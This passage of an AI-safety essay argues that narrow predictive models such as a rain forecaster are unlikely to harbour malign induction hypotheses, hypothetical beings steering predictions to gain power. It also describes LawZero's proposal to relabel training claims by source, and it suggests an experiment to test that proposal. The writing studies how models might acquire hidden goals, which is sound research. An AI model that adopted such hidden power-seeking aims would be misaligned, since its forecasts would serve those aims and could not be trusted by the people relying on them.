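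A limit on running time still makes a big difference. A rain model with a million weights performs about two million additions and multiplications per forecast, far too few to simulate a civilisation, so the beings' hypothesis would need a shortcut. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that it could reason abstractly about what such beings would do, and that a program doing this might be both short and fast. It also reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably safe from this problem if they don't reuse weights, since every step of computation then needs its own weights. Many real networks, including transformers, reuse weights, but each still has a fixed limit on its computation. Gradient descent also adjusts one network gradually rather than comparing all possible programs.

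Narrow data also limit how complex a useful hypothesis can be. Forty years of records give the airport's model about 14,600 days to predict. If it rains on 30% of them, even perfect foresight would save only about 12,900 bits compared with forecasting 30% every day. A hypothesis that takes more bits than that to describe can't save enough to offset its length. Xu's estimate for the beings' universe, 80 to 8,000 bits, is below that limit, but it leaves out the bits needed to single out this airport's archive, and ordinary meteorology would already provide most of the possible savings. The beings would also have little reason to influence the airport's forecasts, because they are looking for decisions that would give them power in another universe. A global weather archive is large enough to avoid the limit on description length, but not the limits on computation or motive. The argument therefore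 gives almost no reason to expect goals in a narrow network.

### Recording who said it

LawZero's approach to keeping Scientist AI from learning human goals is to relabel most claims in its training data, so that "X" becomes "a certain source wrote X". The model then has to explain why someone wrote X. The writer might have been informed, mistaken or lying.

Suppose 80% of products are safe, and companies call safe products safe 99% of the time and unsafe ones safe 90% of the time. A model that imitates companies will write "this product is safe" 97% of the time, but a product that a company calls safe has only an 81% chance of being safe. Ordinary text prediction trains a model to estimate the probability that a company will make the claim. Relabelling lets people ask for the probability that the claim is true, and treats the company's wish to sell its product as a fact about the company.

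The model still has to represent that wish to predict what the company will write. Relabelling is meant to stop the wish from shaping the model's answers about what is true, but people could undo the protection by asking what a particular person would do next and then acting on the forecast. Relabelling also doesn't rule out hypotheses that contain agents, because those would fit relabelled data just as well.

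Narrow datasets often have such labels already. A chess record shows that White moved a rook, but not whether the move was wise. A weather archive could likewise record that a thermometer read 22°C, and the model would have to infer whether the reading was accurate.

Researchers could test relabelling directly in text by training two language models on the same documents, with the claims relabelled for only one of them. They could then ask both models how likely various claims are, while varying who makes each claim and what that person stands to gain. If relabelling works, the model trained on relabelled claims should adjust its answers for each source's reliability and be less likely to repeat whatever a source wants people to believe.
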